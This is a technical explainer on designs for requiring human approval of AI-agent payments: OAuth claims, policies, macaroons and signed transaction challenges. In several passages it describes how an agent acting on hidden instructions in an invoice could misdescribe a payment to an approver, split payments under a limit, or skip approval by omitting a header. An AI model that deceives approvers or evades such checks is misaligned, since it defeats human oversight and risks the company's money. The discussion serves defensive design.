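All of these problems assume a service that tries to apply the profile. Most existing services don't, and they are subject to Jones and colleagues' rule about ignoring unknown claims. The rule usefully lets an issuer add a claim without breaking every service that accepts its tokens. A service can safely ignore a claim about a customer's preferred language, but if it ignores one that takes away part of a permission, it will treat the permission as wider than the issuer intended.

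Cruz acknowledges that services outside the profile may receive AAP tokens and will ignore the new claims. Nobody may treat those services as enforcing the claims. The profile offers no automatic way to find out whether a service enforces oversight, so whoever runs the authorization server needs to keep a list of services that do.

The migration plan makes the issue more pressing. In its first phase, the authorization server puts both the old `scope` claim and the new `capabilities` claim in each token. Older services rely on `scope`, while services that support the profile must ignore it for the actions the profile governs. If the company copies every permission into both claims, an older accounts service will act on `scope` alone and make payments without approval.

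The company can avoid this by leaving out of the scope anything that needs approval:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://accounts.company.example",
  "scope": "invoice.read payment.draft",
  "capabilities": [
    { "action": "invoice.read" },
    { "action": "payment.draft" },
    { "action": "payment.execute" }
  ],
  "oversight": {
    "requires_human_approval_for": ["payment.execute"],
    "approval_reference": "https://approvals.company.example/payments"
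  }
}
```

An older service that checks scopes lets this agent read invoices and draft payments, but not send money, because the scopes don't include that permission. A service that supports the profile finds the permission in `capabilities` and the condition in `oversight`, and holds the payment. When the older service doesn't read the `oversight` claim, the company now loses some convenience but no money.

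This arrangement fails with a service that has implemented capabilities but not oversight, as a developer might after following the twelve steps. That service would find `payment.execute` among the capabilities and make the payment. The arrangement also fails with a service that accepts any valid token without checking its scope. The company can use the audience claim to handle both cases. The authorization server includes `payment.execute` only in tokens for services that have passed a test. The test can be as simple as requesting a listed action with a token that permits it and checking that the service refuses with `aap_approval_required`. The audience must be narrow enough, because if the old and new versions of the accounts service share one audience value, a token meant for the new version will also work at the old one.

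The strictest option is to leave `payment.execute` out of every token until someone has approved a payment. A service then can't send money by ignoring a claim, because the token doesn't grant that permission. However, each payment requires an extra request to the authorization server, and the new token must still be limited to the payment that the manager approved.

A marker requiring services to reject a token if they don't understand the claims it lists would address the problem more directly. OpenID Federation defines a claim for this, `crit`, which is also in the registry. The Agent Authorization Profile doesn't use `crit`, and adding it wouldn't help with existing services, because they would ignore it like any other claim they don't recognise.

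A new token type would work better, because the standard profile for JWT access tokens already requires services to check the type in the header. A service that accepts only `at+jwt` would reject a token of another type before reading its claims. Cruz doesn't define a new type. In the draft's token exchange example, one sample token has the generic type `JWT` and the other has none, so a service that checks types strictly should refuse both, while one that skips the check would accept them and ignore the oversight claim.

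### Reference implementation and tests

Cruz reports a reference implementation in Python, with an authorization server and a resource server. Cruz rates it as alpha, an early stage of development, and says it covers every mandatory requirement in the chapters on validation and token issuance. If so, it refuses listed actions, because the validation chapter requires it to. The code is on GitHub under the project's account, aapspec, where aapspec's *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP)* gives instructions for running both servers. These are the project's own descriptions, and they don't include measurements from an organisation using the profile with real agents.

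The project has also published test vectors, which are sample tokens with requests and the result a correct service should give. aapspec's *AAP Test Vectors* lists 15 files with more than 80 test cases, and most of the files cover rate limits, domains, delegation and malformed tokens. One file covers oversight, in the category for valid tokens. None of the files for invalid tokens, broken limits or edge cases is listed as testing oversight.

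The only oversight test, `03-cms-agent-with-oversight.json`, is in the valid category. Implementations must correctly reject the tests for invalid tokens and broken limits, but passing the tests for valid tokens and edge cases is only recommended. A service could therefore fail the oversight test, publish the article without asking anyone, and still meet the mandatory part of the test suite. A company that buys such a service should ask for its result on that test.

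## Other ways to encode an approval condition

Cruz's oversight list can't include the £1,000 limit, and a service that ignores the list will send the money without approval. Other designs avoid one or both problems by putting the condition elsewhere. The company can withhold the permission until a manager agrees, describe the limit in a structured field, send the rule as a short program, use a token that works only with a second token from an approval service, or have the service look up the rule during the call.

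### Issuing the permission only after approval

In the morning, the agent gets a token with the scope `invoice.read payment.draft`. At 15:20 it drafts the payment to Example Ltd and asks the authorization server for a token to send it. The server applies the £1,000 rule, contacts the finance manager and makes the agent wait. *AAuth*, an Internet-Draft of March 2026, provides for this kind of wait. The agent polls (repeatedly asks) for the result while the authorization server obtains approval from a user or a policy check.

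The manager agrees at 16:45, and the authorization server issues a second token. This is the part that matters, with made-up names for the payment fields:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://accounts.company.example",
  "exp": 1791393300,
  "jti": "9be2c7d0",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "supplier_payment",
    "actions": ["payment.execute"],
    "amount": "5000.00",
    "currency": "GBP",
    "payee_account": "example-ltd-main"
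  }]
}
```

The accounts service then has four steps:

1. Check the signature, issuer, audience and expiry time (17:15) as usual.
2. Compare the requested action, amount, currency and payee account with the token, and refuse if any of them differs.
3. Check that it has not already accepted a payment under the identifier `9be2c7d0`, and record the identifier.
4. Send the money.

The £1,000 threshold and the finance manager appear nowhere in this token, because the authorization server has already dealt with both.

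This design needs an extra request for every payment, and the service must trust that the authorization server asked someone for approval. With *Txn Challenge*, an Internet-Draft of June 2026, the service can apply the threshold itself. It answers the agent's first attempt with a challenge, which the agent takes to the authorization server. That server checks the challenge, obtains any approval it needs and issues a token describing the approved operation.

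### A limit in the authorization details

The `authorization_details` field comes from an existing standard. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, defined it to carry more detail than a scope can, and the IETF published the specification as RFC 9396 in May 2023. Each entry has a type, and whoever defines the type can add fields to it. Besides describing a single approved payment, an entry can set a standing limit:

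```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "supplier_payment",
    "actions": ["payment.execute"],
    "currency": "GBP",
    "max_amount": "1000.00"
  },
  {
    "type": "supplier_payment",
    "actions": ["payment.execute"],
    "approval": {
      "role": "finance-manager",
      "exclude": ["clerk-1842"],
      "valid_for": "30 minutes"
    }
  }
]
```

The service first looks for an entry that covers the payment and has no `approval` field. A payment of £1,000 matches such an entry and goes through. If there is no match, the service looks for an entry that covers the payment and has an `approval` field, and then for evidence that a finance manager agreed. At 15:20 it finds the entry but no evidence, so it holds the £5,000 payment. The second entry names no currency so that it also covers payments in euros, which always need approval under the company's rule.

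This works only if `supplier_payment` is defined so that the entries are alternatives and a missing currency means any currency. RFC 9396 supplies common fields such as `actions` and `locations`, but the type's designer defines the rest. The accounts vendor and the bank may well define different types for the same payment, and the company's authorization server then has to write the £1,000 rule twice.

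As with Cruz's profile, leaving `payment.execute` out of the scope means that older services, which don't read the entry, will refuse the payment. A service that reads the entry but doesn't recognise the `approval` field is more dangerous, because it would treat the entry as permitting payments of any size and send the £5,000 without approval. To prevent this, the type's definition should require services to reject entries with unknown fields. Alternatively, the company can leave out the second entry and issue a token for each large payment after approval.

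### A policy that the service runs

Fields can express only the tests that their designer thought of. *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a policy in the authorization details instead, under a type called `rego_policy`. Rego is the language of the Open Policy Agent, a program that returns allow-or-deny decisions. The proposal is an individual draft (revision 00, 9 June 2026) that expires on 11 December. *Cedar Profile for OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Cecchetti, 2024) had proposed something similar for the Cedar policy language, but that draft lapsed in August 2024.

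One of the sample policies in the June draft allows purchases up to $50. Rewritten for the accounts agent, it might look like this:

```rego
package agent

default allow = false

allow if input.action in {"invoice.read", "payment.draft"}

allow if {
  input.action == "payment.execute"
  input.currency == "GBP"
  input.amount <= 1000
}

allow if {
  input.action == "payment.execute"
  input.approval.role == "finance-manager"
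  input.approval.person != "clerk-1842"
  input.approval.amount == input.amount
  input.approval.currency == input.currency
  input.approval.payee_account == input.payee_account
}
```

Any one of the three `allow` rules is enough to permit the request. The service loads the policy from the token into a policy engine, fills `input` with the request's details and evaluates `allow`. It proceeds if the result is true, refuses with status 403 if the result is false or missing, and refuses with status 500 if the engine fails. At 15:20 there is no approval to put in `input`, so the third rule fails along with the others.

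The service has to fill `input.approval` from evidence that it has checked. Liu and colleagues put agent-supplied data under a separate name, `input.context`, so a policy that read the approval from there would be relying on the agent's own claim. The agent's developer and the service also agree privately on what `input` contains, typically through a developer guide, and misunderstandings can be expensive. If the policy's author writes 100000, meaning pence (£1,000), and the service supplies amounts in pounds, the agent can send £100,000 without approval.

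A plain true or false also doesn't let the service distinguish "ask the finance manager" from "never do this". The June draft's error format has a `confirmation_required` flag, but it sends the agent to the resource owner for consent to a new policy, and in the accounts example the resource owner would again be the clerk.

Normally the agent proposes the policy, and the authorization server approves it before signing the token. The server must check that the proposed actions and locations fall within the agent's registered permissions. This check doesn't cover amounts, so a proposal with a limit of £10,000 would pass as easily as one with a limit of £1,000. The server may apply its own transaction limits or ask the resource owner, but it can't always work out what a policy permits. Whether one Rego policy is stricter than another is undecidable in general, meaning no program can determine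 it for every pair. The draft allows the company to avoid this problem by writing the policy itself and registering it in advance.

The accounts vendor has to run code written by its customers or their agents. One badly written text-matching pattern can stall the policy engine, so the June draft requires services to run policies in isolation, with time limits and restrictions on dangerous functions such as network calls.

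#### How the policy travels

Liu's drafts of 2026 differ in how much of the policy the token contains. Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Operation Authorization*, had the agent propose a Rego policy in a claim called `agent_operation_proposal`. The issued token then contained only a name for it:

```json
"agent_operation_authorization": { "policy_id": "opa-policy-789" }
```

The service has to look up the policy that the authorization server registered under this name. That draft's second revision, from March, expired on 17 September. Its example shows how a policy can differ from what the user agreed to. The user confirms the text "Add items under $50 to cart", with a deadline of 23:59 on 11 November. The token's expiry time enforces the deadline, but the proposed policy tests only whether an amount is at most 50. If the authorization server registers it unchanged, the policy doesn't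 confine the agent to the shopping cart.

The June draft puts the whole policy in the token, or replaces it with a `policy_ref` claim containing an identifier and, optionally, an address and a hash. If there is a hash, the service must check that the policy it fetched matches. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine this draft with several others. Theirs is an informational draft, revision 00 of 6 July, and it expires on 7 January 2027. The sample token gives a web address for the policy and no hash:

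```json
"policy": {
  "type": "rego",
  "uri": "https://as.external.example/policies/policy-abc123",
  "entry_point": "allow"
}
```

The signature on this token protects the policy's address but not the policy itself, so whoever controls the address can change the rule for tokens already in use. A company can use this to lower its limit, but an attacker who gains access to the policy store can also change the rule. Including a hash of the policy in the token prevents both changes.

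Size may determine whether a policy goes inside the token. The accounts policy above is about half a kilobyte, well under the 4 KB maximum that the June draft recommends for policies inside tokens, but rules for dozens of operations could exceed that. Anyone who can decode the token can also read the policy. This includes the agent, which can then see the exact amount below which no human approval is required.

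### A macaroon that needs a second token

A macaroon is a token with built-in restrictions, called caveats. Anyone who holds it can add caveats, but nobody can remove them. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) introduced the design for cloud services. Third-party caveats suit approvals particularly well because they make the token valid only with proof from another service that a condition has been met.

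Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Without the key, nobody can produce the right code. The accounts service starts with a root key K that only it holds, and uses each code as the key for the next:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, caveat 1)
s2 = HMAC(s1, caveat 2)
```

The macaroon includes only the last code, as its signature. An agent that holds s2 can compute a new code for an extra caveat, but it can't compute s1 from s2, and it would need s1 to remove caveat 2.

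A third-party caveat makes the macaroon unusable until another service confirms something. To add one, the accounts service creates a random key R and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat:

```
identifier:  mac-7731
caveat 1:    operation == payment.execute
caveat 2:    time < 18:00
caveat 3:    ask approvals.company.example
             for the approval service:  Enc(A, R + "finance manager

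approves, not clerk-1842")
             for the accounts service:  Enc(s2, R)
signature:   s3
```

Here A is a key that the approval service shares with the accounts service. At 15:20 the agent sends the first encrypted part to the approval service, together with the details of the payment. The approval service decrypts the condition and asks the finance manager. When she agrees, it issues a second macaroon, called a discharge:

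```
identifier:  the part of caveat 3 meant for the approval service
caveat 1:    amount == 5000.00 GBP
caveat 2:    payee_account == example-ltd-main
caveat 3:    time < 17:15
signature:   a chain of codes starting from R
```

The agent binds the discharge to the original macaroon by hashing their signatures together, so that nobody who intercepts the discharge can use it with a different macaroon. It then sends both with the payment request. The accounts service:

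1. recomputes the codes from K and checks the operation and time
2. decrypts R at the third-party caveat, using s2
3. finds the discharge with the matching identifier, recomputes its codes from R, and checks the amount, payee account and time
4. compares the resulting signatures with those it received, and refuses if either differs.

The caveats inside the discharge limit the approval to a specific payee and amount. Suppose hidden instructions lead the agent to falsely tell the approval service that it is paying a stationer £50. The manager may well agree, but the resulting discharge works only for a £50 payment to that stationer. The agent could still use it to pay the same bill twice before 17:15 unless the service records that the discharge has been used.

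Macaroons also handle unknown conditions better than JWTs do. Birgisson and colleagues specify that a service accepts a caveat only if it has established that the caveat is true for the current request. A service that doesn't understand a caveat can't establish this, so it refuses the request.

The £1,000 threshold is awkward to encode because every caveat in a macaroon has to hold. An agent with only the macaroon above would need approval even for small purchases, such as printer paper. The simplest solution is to give the agent a second macaroon that has a caveat limiting payments to £1,000 but no approval caveat, and let it choose which to send. Birgisson and colleagues also suggest extending the format so that a service can accept any one of several caveats.

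A bigger difficulty is that only a service with the root key can check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can create macaroons without caveats. This suits a company that runs its own accounts service. If a vendor runs the service, either the vendor has to create the macaroons or the company has to share a key with it. The accounts service also learns R when it checks the payment, so it could have forged the discharge itself. An auditor who suspects the vendor therefore learns little from a discharge. Birgisson and colleagues outline a version based on public keys that avoids these problems but takes more computing time. Verifying a macaroon took about 0.1 milliseconds in their Python prototype, which is a negligible delay if a manager takes an hour to answer.

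Madden's slides *Macaroons* (2024) show how to use macaroons as OAuth tokens. The service sends the macaroon to the authorization server, which checks it, including its caveats and discharges. OAuth calls this step introspection. The service then needs no key, but it cannot check tokens by itself. Madden also gives reasons not to use macaroons, chiefly that they have no standard and that the software library everyone copies is quirky and not widely liked.

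### Asking a policy engine during the call

The company can also leave the agent's original token alone, with `payment.execute` in its scope, and have the accounts service ask a policy engine about each call. The token may contain the name of a policy, or nothing about approval at all. AuthZEN, a set of specifications from the OpenID Foundation, gives such questions a common format. According to Axiomatics, a company that sells authorization software, a request has to name a subject, an action and a resource, and may add context:

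```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "accounts-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "payment.execute" },
  "resource": { "type": "payment", "id": "draft-5521" },
  "context":  { "amount": "5000.00", "currency": "GBP",
                "payee_account": "example-ltd-main" }
}
```

The service validates the token, sends this request and receives `"decision": true` or `"decision": false`. The engine can use information that wasn't available when the token was issued, such as who is covering for the finance manager this afternoon.

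*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) lets the engine mark its refusal of a payment that needs approval as one that a person may lift. The service must still refuse the payment, but it can submit a request for access and receive a handle to track it. After the manager approves, the service queries the engine again, and the engine decides afresh under the rules then in force. If the company discovers at 17:00 that the invoice is a duplicate, the engine can refuse the payment even though the manager approved it at 16:45. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced on 15 June that its AuthZEN working group had adopted the profile as an official draft. The profile therefore has more backing than the individual IETF drafts, but it is still only Draft 1.

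*Authorization denied is no longer enough*, a post on McGuinness's blog, describes what happens without such a profile. The agent gets stuck, someone glances at a Slack message and clicks "approve", and a colleague changes a setting or widens the agent's access to let it through. The wider access may easily outlast the payment that prompted it.

#### The case for keeping policy out of tokens

*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) defines no new claims. Products may add private claims, but agents and services must be able to work together without them. Kumar leaves policy languages, payments and budget ledgers to other specifications, on the grounds that each needs its own security analysis. Policy and budgets were part of the core until this revision. The document, `draft-mishra-oauth-agent-grants-02`, is an individual draft dated August 2026. It is intended for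 informational status and expires on 3 March 2027.

Leaving the oversight claim out of the token means a service can't ignore one it doesn't recognize. It also keeps tokens small and reveals less about the company. Kumar's draft still allows limits in tokens. For financial limits, it recommends authorization details with a clear amount and currency instead of a bare number in a claim. The draft doesn't show how well the minimal approach works in practice, because its reference implementation, Grantex, was incomplete at the end of August and did not yet check proofs of possession at the services being called.

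Ibrahim and Li similarly want every action checked against the agent's authority at the moment of the request, using circumstances such as time and network location. They also want agents to reuse a company's existing access rules. A policy engine can apply the rule for human clerks to agents, and an administrator who lowers the limit to £500 doesn't have to wait for old tokens to expire before the change takes effect.

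#### The case for a signed condition

Policy engines work well inside one organisation. Liu and colleagues argue that they don't work for an agent that calls services belonging to several organisations, because the agent's limits have to travel with it. An accounts vendor with 400 customers would have to import 400 sets of rules, or call 400 engines and cope whenever one was down. If a customer's engine is unreachable, the vendor can either stop all of that customer's payments or let them through unchecked, whereas a signed condition would let it keep sending the small ones.

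The signature also helps in a dispute. If the vendor sends £5,000 without approval, the company can point to the £1,000 limit in the token the vendor accepted. If the limit came from an engine, the two sides would have to compare logs, and each would control its own.

A run-time check also works only if the service makes it. The agent's token includes `payment.execute`, so a service that never calls the engine will send the money, just as it would if it ignored the oversight claim. The company could put a gateway in front of the service to call the engine, but it would then have to block every route around the gateway.

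### Comparing the designs

The table assumes that the company leaves `payment.execute` out of the scope wherever the design allows it.

| | Permission after approval | Authorization details | Rego policy | Macaroon | Policy engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 threshold | Applied by the authorization server | In a field | In the code | Needs two macaroons | Applied by the engine |
| Naming an approver | At the authorization server | In a field, if the type has one | In the code, if the service supplies the approver's role | In the encrypted caveat | At the engine |
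| Checking offline | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the policy is in the token | Only with the root key | Only if the engine runs at the service |
| Changing the rule after issue | Applies to the next payment token | Waits for expiry | Waits for expiry, unless the token has an address without a hash | Approval service can change its practice at once; caveats stay | At once |
| Token size | Small | Grows with each entry | Up to 4 KB recommended for the policy | Grows with each caveat, plus the discharge | Unchanged |
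| Disclosure of internal policy | Only the approved payment | Limit and approver's role | The whole rule, if in the token | Ordinary caveats, but not the approval condition | None in the token |
| Service doesn't understand the condition | Refuses | Refuses, unless it reads the entry and skips the approval field | Refuses, unless it acts on the listed actions alone | Refuses | Sends the money |

"Checking offline" refers to the condition. Checking that a manager approved the £5,000 also requires evidence that the service can verify by itself.

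If the company runs its own accounts service, a policy engine or a simple rule in the service's settings is probably enough. If a vendor runs it, combining two of the designs would work better. The agent's ordinary token can contain authorization details that allow payments up to £1,000, and the authorization server can issue a separate token for each larger payment once the manager approves it. Small payments then need no extra request, and the vendor needs neither a policy language nor a field for approvers. Rego is worthwhile when the rules vary a lot between customers and the vendor already runs a policy engine. Macaroons best suit a service that issues its own tokens and leaves approval to someone else.

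### Why a payment limit does not cap the total

If the agent makes ten payments of £900 to Example Ltd in one afternoon, the Rego rule `input.amount <= 1000` returns true each time, and £9,000 leaves the account without anyone's approval. A maximum in the authorization details or a macaroon caveat gives the same result, because none of these tokens records earlier payments.

A condition can refer to a total if the service supplies one:

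```rego
input.paid_last_24h + input.amount <= 1000
```

The first payment passes because 0 + 900 is below the limit. The second brings the total to £1,800, so it needs approval. The rule fits in a token, but the figure in `paid_last_24h` has to come from a record that somebody updates after every payment.

The service should keep that record by company and payee account, because a per-token total goes back to zero each time the agent renews its token, which happens every hour in the accounts example. If two requests arrive together, the service can read a total of £0 for both and let both through, so it has to reserve the first request's £900 before it checks the second, and release that amount if the payment fails. The company also has to decide whether approved payments count toward the total. If they do, the £5,000 payment uses up the allowance, and every small payment to Example Ltd needs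 approval for the next 24 hours.

A record at one service also excludes payments made elsewhere. If the agent can pay through both the accounts service and the bank, each may allow £900. The company can have both services check a shared ledger, or give each a fixed share of the limit, such as £500. Alternatively, the authorization server can issue a separate token for every payment, however small, and keep the total itself. That total would include every payment the server had permitted, whether or not it was completed, so the services would need to report any tokens the agent didn't use.

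For minor breaches of a limit, Liu and colleagues recommend that agents look for an alternative within the limit before asking for a new authorization, so that long tasks aren't constantly interrupted. This advice could encourage agents to split payments. For example, an agent could pay the £5,000 invoice in instalments of £1,000.

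## How a verifier stops an action and obtains approval

Before a service can release the £5,000 payment it has held back, someone has to ask the finance manager, and her answer has to come back in a form the service can check. Cruz's profile ends with a refusal and a link, whereas *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process, from the refusal to a successful second attempt.

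Their document, `draft-rosomakho-oauth-txn-challenge-00`, is a June 2026 Internet-Draft intended for the standards track, and it expires on 27 December 2026. The IETF (2026) lists slides about it for the OAuth working group's 23 July session. In *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, DeCock (2026) calls it an early draft that he is watching particularly closely, and cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts competing for the working group's attention. His employer, Duende, sells authorization server software and in August 2026 was still considering support for authorization details, which the challenge depends on.

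### The refused request

The draft distinguishes the agent, which is the software that calls the service, from the client, which is the application that communicates with the authorization server. One program often fills both roles. For the accounts agent, the client could be the desktop application that the agent runs in. Under the draft, the client carries out checks, and the agent is trusted only to pass along what it receives.

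At 15:20 the agent asks the accounts service to pay Example Ltd. Along with its usual token, it sends a header to show that it can handle a challenge:

```
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: accounts.company.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
Accept-Txn-Challenge: ?1

{ "amount": "5000.00", "currency": "GBP",
  "payee_account": "example-ltd-main" }
```

The value `?1` means "true". If an agent omits this header, the service must not send a challenge unless it already knows that the client supports challenges, but it can still refuse the payment with an ordinary error. The header should affect only which error the service returns. A developer might mistakenly write code that makes the payment when the header is missing, and an agent could then avoid approval by omitting it.

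The payment is above £1,000, so the service replies:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  error="transaction_authorization_required",
  transaction_challenge="eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiIs..."
```

Rosomakho and colleagues recommend status 401 here, whereas Cruz uses 403. Software that treats every 401 as a sign of an expired token would renew its token and retry, receiving a new challenge each time, so the agent's developer has to make the software read the error code.

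The draft leaves the service to decide which requests need a challenge. The £1,000 threshold could come from the service's own settings, a policy engine, or a limit in the authorization details of the agent's token.

### What the challenge contains

The long string in the reply is a JWT that the service has signed. Decoded, the challenge for this payment might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://accounts.company.example",
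  "aud": "https://auth.company.example",
  "iat": 1791386400,
  "exp": 1791386700,
  "jti": "challenge-2207",
  "txn": "payment-5521",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "supplier_payment",
    "actions": ["payment.execute"],
    "amount": "5000.00",
    "currency": "GBP",
    "payee_account": "example-ltd-main"
  }],
  "reason": "Payments above £1,000 need approval.",
  "act": { "sub": "accounts-agent" }
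}
```

The issuer is now the accounts service, and the audience is the authorization server it trusts to obtain approval, which can be different from the server that issued the agent's original token. The challenge expires after five minutes, but this limit covers only its delivery to the authorization server. The finance manager's time to answer is counted separately.

The `jti` claim identifies the challenge, while `txn` identifies the payment and will reappear in the new token. The `reason` claim gives an explanation for people to read. The optional `act` claim names the agent that made the request, so that nobody can use an approval obtained for one agent to authorise another agent's payment. The service can also add a web address with more information, such as a copy of the invoice, but the page's contents must not override the signed details unless a further specification defines how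 to authenticate them.

Rosomakho and colleagues also give the example of a £5,000 payment to Example Ltd, but they identify the payee only by name. Whoever designs the payment type should add the account, as above.

The service signs the challenge with a private key and publishes the matching public key. The client and the authorization server must both check the signature before they show the challenge's contents to anyone or rely on them.

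### Why the service writes the description

The agent must pass on the challenge unchanged rather than summarise it. Suppose an invoice contains hidden instructions to pay a fraudster £5,000 and describe the payment to the approver as £50 for stationery. A confirmation box that relies on the agent's summary would show the false description. The accounts service builds its description from the request it received, so the manager sees £5,000 and the fraudster's account. If the agent alters that description, the signature check fails.

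The agent may add an explanation, but the client must treat it as advisory and can't base the approval screen on it. DeCock considers this the main advantage over current agent systems, which often rely on a confirmation box that the service can't verify.

If a forged invoice has fooled the agent, the challenge will accurately describe a payment to the forger, and the manager still has to notice that the account is unfamiliar. The service has the payment history, so it could help by writing "first payment to this account" in the `reason`, a warning that a deceived agent would be unlikely to give.

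The signature may also cover text the agent supplied. For example, the agent could write "already agreed with the finance director" in a payment's reference field, and the service might copy this into the authorization details and sign it. The signature would prove only that the service put those words in the challenge. A good approval screen would therefore show such text separately from the fields the service has checked.

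Before contacting the authorization server, the client checks the challenge's signature, issuer, audience and expiry time. It may also show the challenge to the user, who can decline to send it. This choice matters more when an outside company runs the authorization server, because that company would learn whom the user is paying and how much.

### Choosing the approver

The client sends the challenge to a new endpoint at the authorization server. The server must check that the challenge is genuine and current, is addressed to this server, and describes the operation well enough. It must also check that it recognises the service, that its policy allows it to issue tokens for this operation there, and that this client is allowed to make the request.

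The authorization server then chooses the approver under its own policy, since the standard claims in the challenge don't include one. The company's rule is therefore split between the accounts service, which applies the £1,000 threshold, and the authorization server, which requires a finance manager's approval. This division is reasonable because the company's own server can look up who holds that role today. The server can also use the amount in the challenge to send larger payments, such as those above £50,000, to the finance director.

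Excluding the clerk takes more work because the `act` claim in this challenge names the agent, not the person who set it up. The server has to look up `clerk-1842` in its own records, or the service has to add the clerk's identity to the challenge.

The draft's definition of an approving party also includes a "policy authority", which may be software. The authorization server can approve an operation immediately without asking anyone, and the draft doesn't require the resulting token to identify who or what approved it. An accounts service that needs a human decision must therefore either trust the server to obtain one or ask for separate evidence of approval.

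If a person has to decide, the server accepts the challenge and replies with an identifier for the pending request:

```json
{
  "transaction_authorization_id": "pending-90c1",
  "expires_in": 14400,
  "interval": 60
}
```

Here the request stays open for four hours, which covers the manager's two hours and the finance director's two. The client asks for the result once a minute and receives `authorization_pending` until the result is ready. At the draft's default interval of five seconds, the client would ask about 1,000 times before the manager agrees at 16:45. The server can tell a client to slow down. It must not give the result to an unauthorised client, even if that client learns the identifier.

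The reply may also include the address of an approval page for the client to open in a browser. This works well when users approve their own purchases. In the accounts example, however, the page would open in the clerk's browser, but the finance manager has to approve. The draft doesn't define how the authorization server contacts her, so the company needs its own channel, such as an approval app on her phone.

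### The second attempt

After the manager agrees, the client's next request returns an access token. The token repeats the `txn` value, names the accounts service as its audience and grants the authorization details from the challenge. The server may narrow those details but must not broaden them. If the manager agreed to only £4,000, the server could issue a token for that amount, but a retry for £5,000 would fail. The draft doesn't make clear whether the agent could send £4,000 under the same challenge, so a new request would be safer.

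The client gives the token to the agent, which repeats its request using the new token instead of the old one. Before it sends the money, the accounts service checks that:

1. the token came from the authorization server named in the challenge, is meant for this service and has not expired
2. its `txn` value matches the challenge for this payment
3. its authorization details permit the requested payment and are consistent with the challenge
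4. the same agent is asking, if the challenge requires this
5. the agent has not already used the token, if the service accepts each token only once.

If the agent changes the payee account at 16:50, the third check stops the payment. A service that skipped this check would let the agent use approval for one payment to make others.

The service has to keep a record of the challenge to make these comparisons. In the accounts example, the finance director could approve the payment as late as 19:20 and the token could last another 30 minutes, so the service has to keep the record until 19:50. If a restart at 16:00 erased the record, the manager's approval would be useless.

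Rosomakho and colleagues recommend but do not require single-use tokens for high-impact operations and for operations that have a further effect each time they run. A payment fits both descriptions. The token in their example lasts two minutes, which is long enough for software to pay twice if the token can be reused.

A single-use token can lead to a duplicate payment if the connection drops just after the service sends the money. The agent receives no confirmation, tries again and gets a refusal. If it then starts over without the token, the manager receives a second request that looks like the first, and she may approve it. The service can prevent this by storing the result under the `txn` value and returning it when the agent repeats the request.

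For high-impact operations, Rosomakho and colleagues also recommend proof of possession. DPoP ties a token to the key of the program that requests it, but here the client requests the token and the agent presents it. The two programs must therefore share that key, or the server must have a way to tie the token to the agent's key.

### When the manager says no

The client receives `access_denied` if the manager refuses and `expired_token` if nobody answers before the request expires. In both cases the authorization server issues no token, so the money stays in the account.

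The accounts service doesn't learn about the refusal, because the answer goes to the client. The agent can attempt the payment again and receive a new challenge. When the client submits it, the manager gets another prompt. The draft doesn't limit these repeats, so they could become the flood of requests that NIST warns about. The authorization server is best placed to stop them because it receives every challenge. After a refusal, it could reject further requests for the same amount and payee until someone at the company lifts the block.

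### Why a fresh login is not approval

RFC 9470, an existing standard for step-up authentication, also lets a service refuse a request and ask for something more. According to *OAuth 2.0 step-up authorization challenge proto* (Lombardo, Babeanu and colleagues, 2025), the standard covers cases where the user's login was too old or used a method that doesn't meet the service's requirements.

In the accounts example, the service could reject the agent's request at 15:20 because the clerk logged in more than six hours ago. The clerk logs in again, perhaps with a passkey, and the agent receives a token that reflects the new login. If the service requires nothing more, it sends the £5,000 without involving the finance manager. As with MCP's step-up authorization, the same token could release the next large payment.

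Rosomakho and colleagues present their challenge as a complement to step-up authentication. The authorization server can require the finance manager to log in again before it shows her the payment. The login helps establish that she is the person answering, and the challenge specifies what she is asked to approve.

### Leaving the description to the client

An informational draft by Lombardo and colleagues extends the step-up idea from logins to permissions. Revision 02, from June 2025, was due to expire on 1 January 2026. Under the draft, the service refuses a request with status 403 and the error `insufficient_authorization`, and it can list what the token lacks, such as a scope, a claim or authorization details. In one example, the service asks for authorization of a €123.50 payment to "Merchant A" and includes the merchant's bank account number, which the payment example in the transaction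 challenge omits.

The draft doesn't require the service to sign this list, and the client writes its own request to the authorization server. A client acting on hidden instructions could ask for permission to pay up to £50,000 when the service had requested approval for only £5,000, and a hurried approver might agree. With a signed challenge, the authorization server must not grant more than the service described. Lombardo and colleagues also send the user's browser to the authorization server, which would again ask the clerk to decide.

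In a mailing-list discussion in May 2026, Lombardo named two difficulties with the draft. The first was defining the range of challenges a service might send, which he said Rosomakho had made easier by concentrating on transactions. The second was where to put the challenge. Protocols such as MCP already use the body of a reply for their own messages, so the challenge has to go in a header, where space is limited. The transaction challenge is also sent in a header. The example in the transaction challenge draft is roughly a kilobyte once encoded, but a batch of 50 payments could be far too long.

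Lombardo was replying to Judith Kahrer, who had proposed a way for the authorization server to request more data from the client. Her proposal was meant for agents whose permissions go beyond what the user currently wants done. The data would help the server evaluate a request, but the client would supply it.

*JWT Authorization Grant Interaction Response* (Parecki, Campbell and Liu, 2026) involves the user when the client requests a token. The draft is for clients that obtain tokens by presenting a signed JWT, without sending the user to a consent page. If the authorization server decides that a request needs user interaction, it replies with `interaction_required` and a web address. The client opens that address in a browser and repeats its original request at intervals until the user has finished. The server can also redirect the browser back to the client to signal that the user has finished,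 but the redirect contains no code or token that an attacker could intercept.

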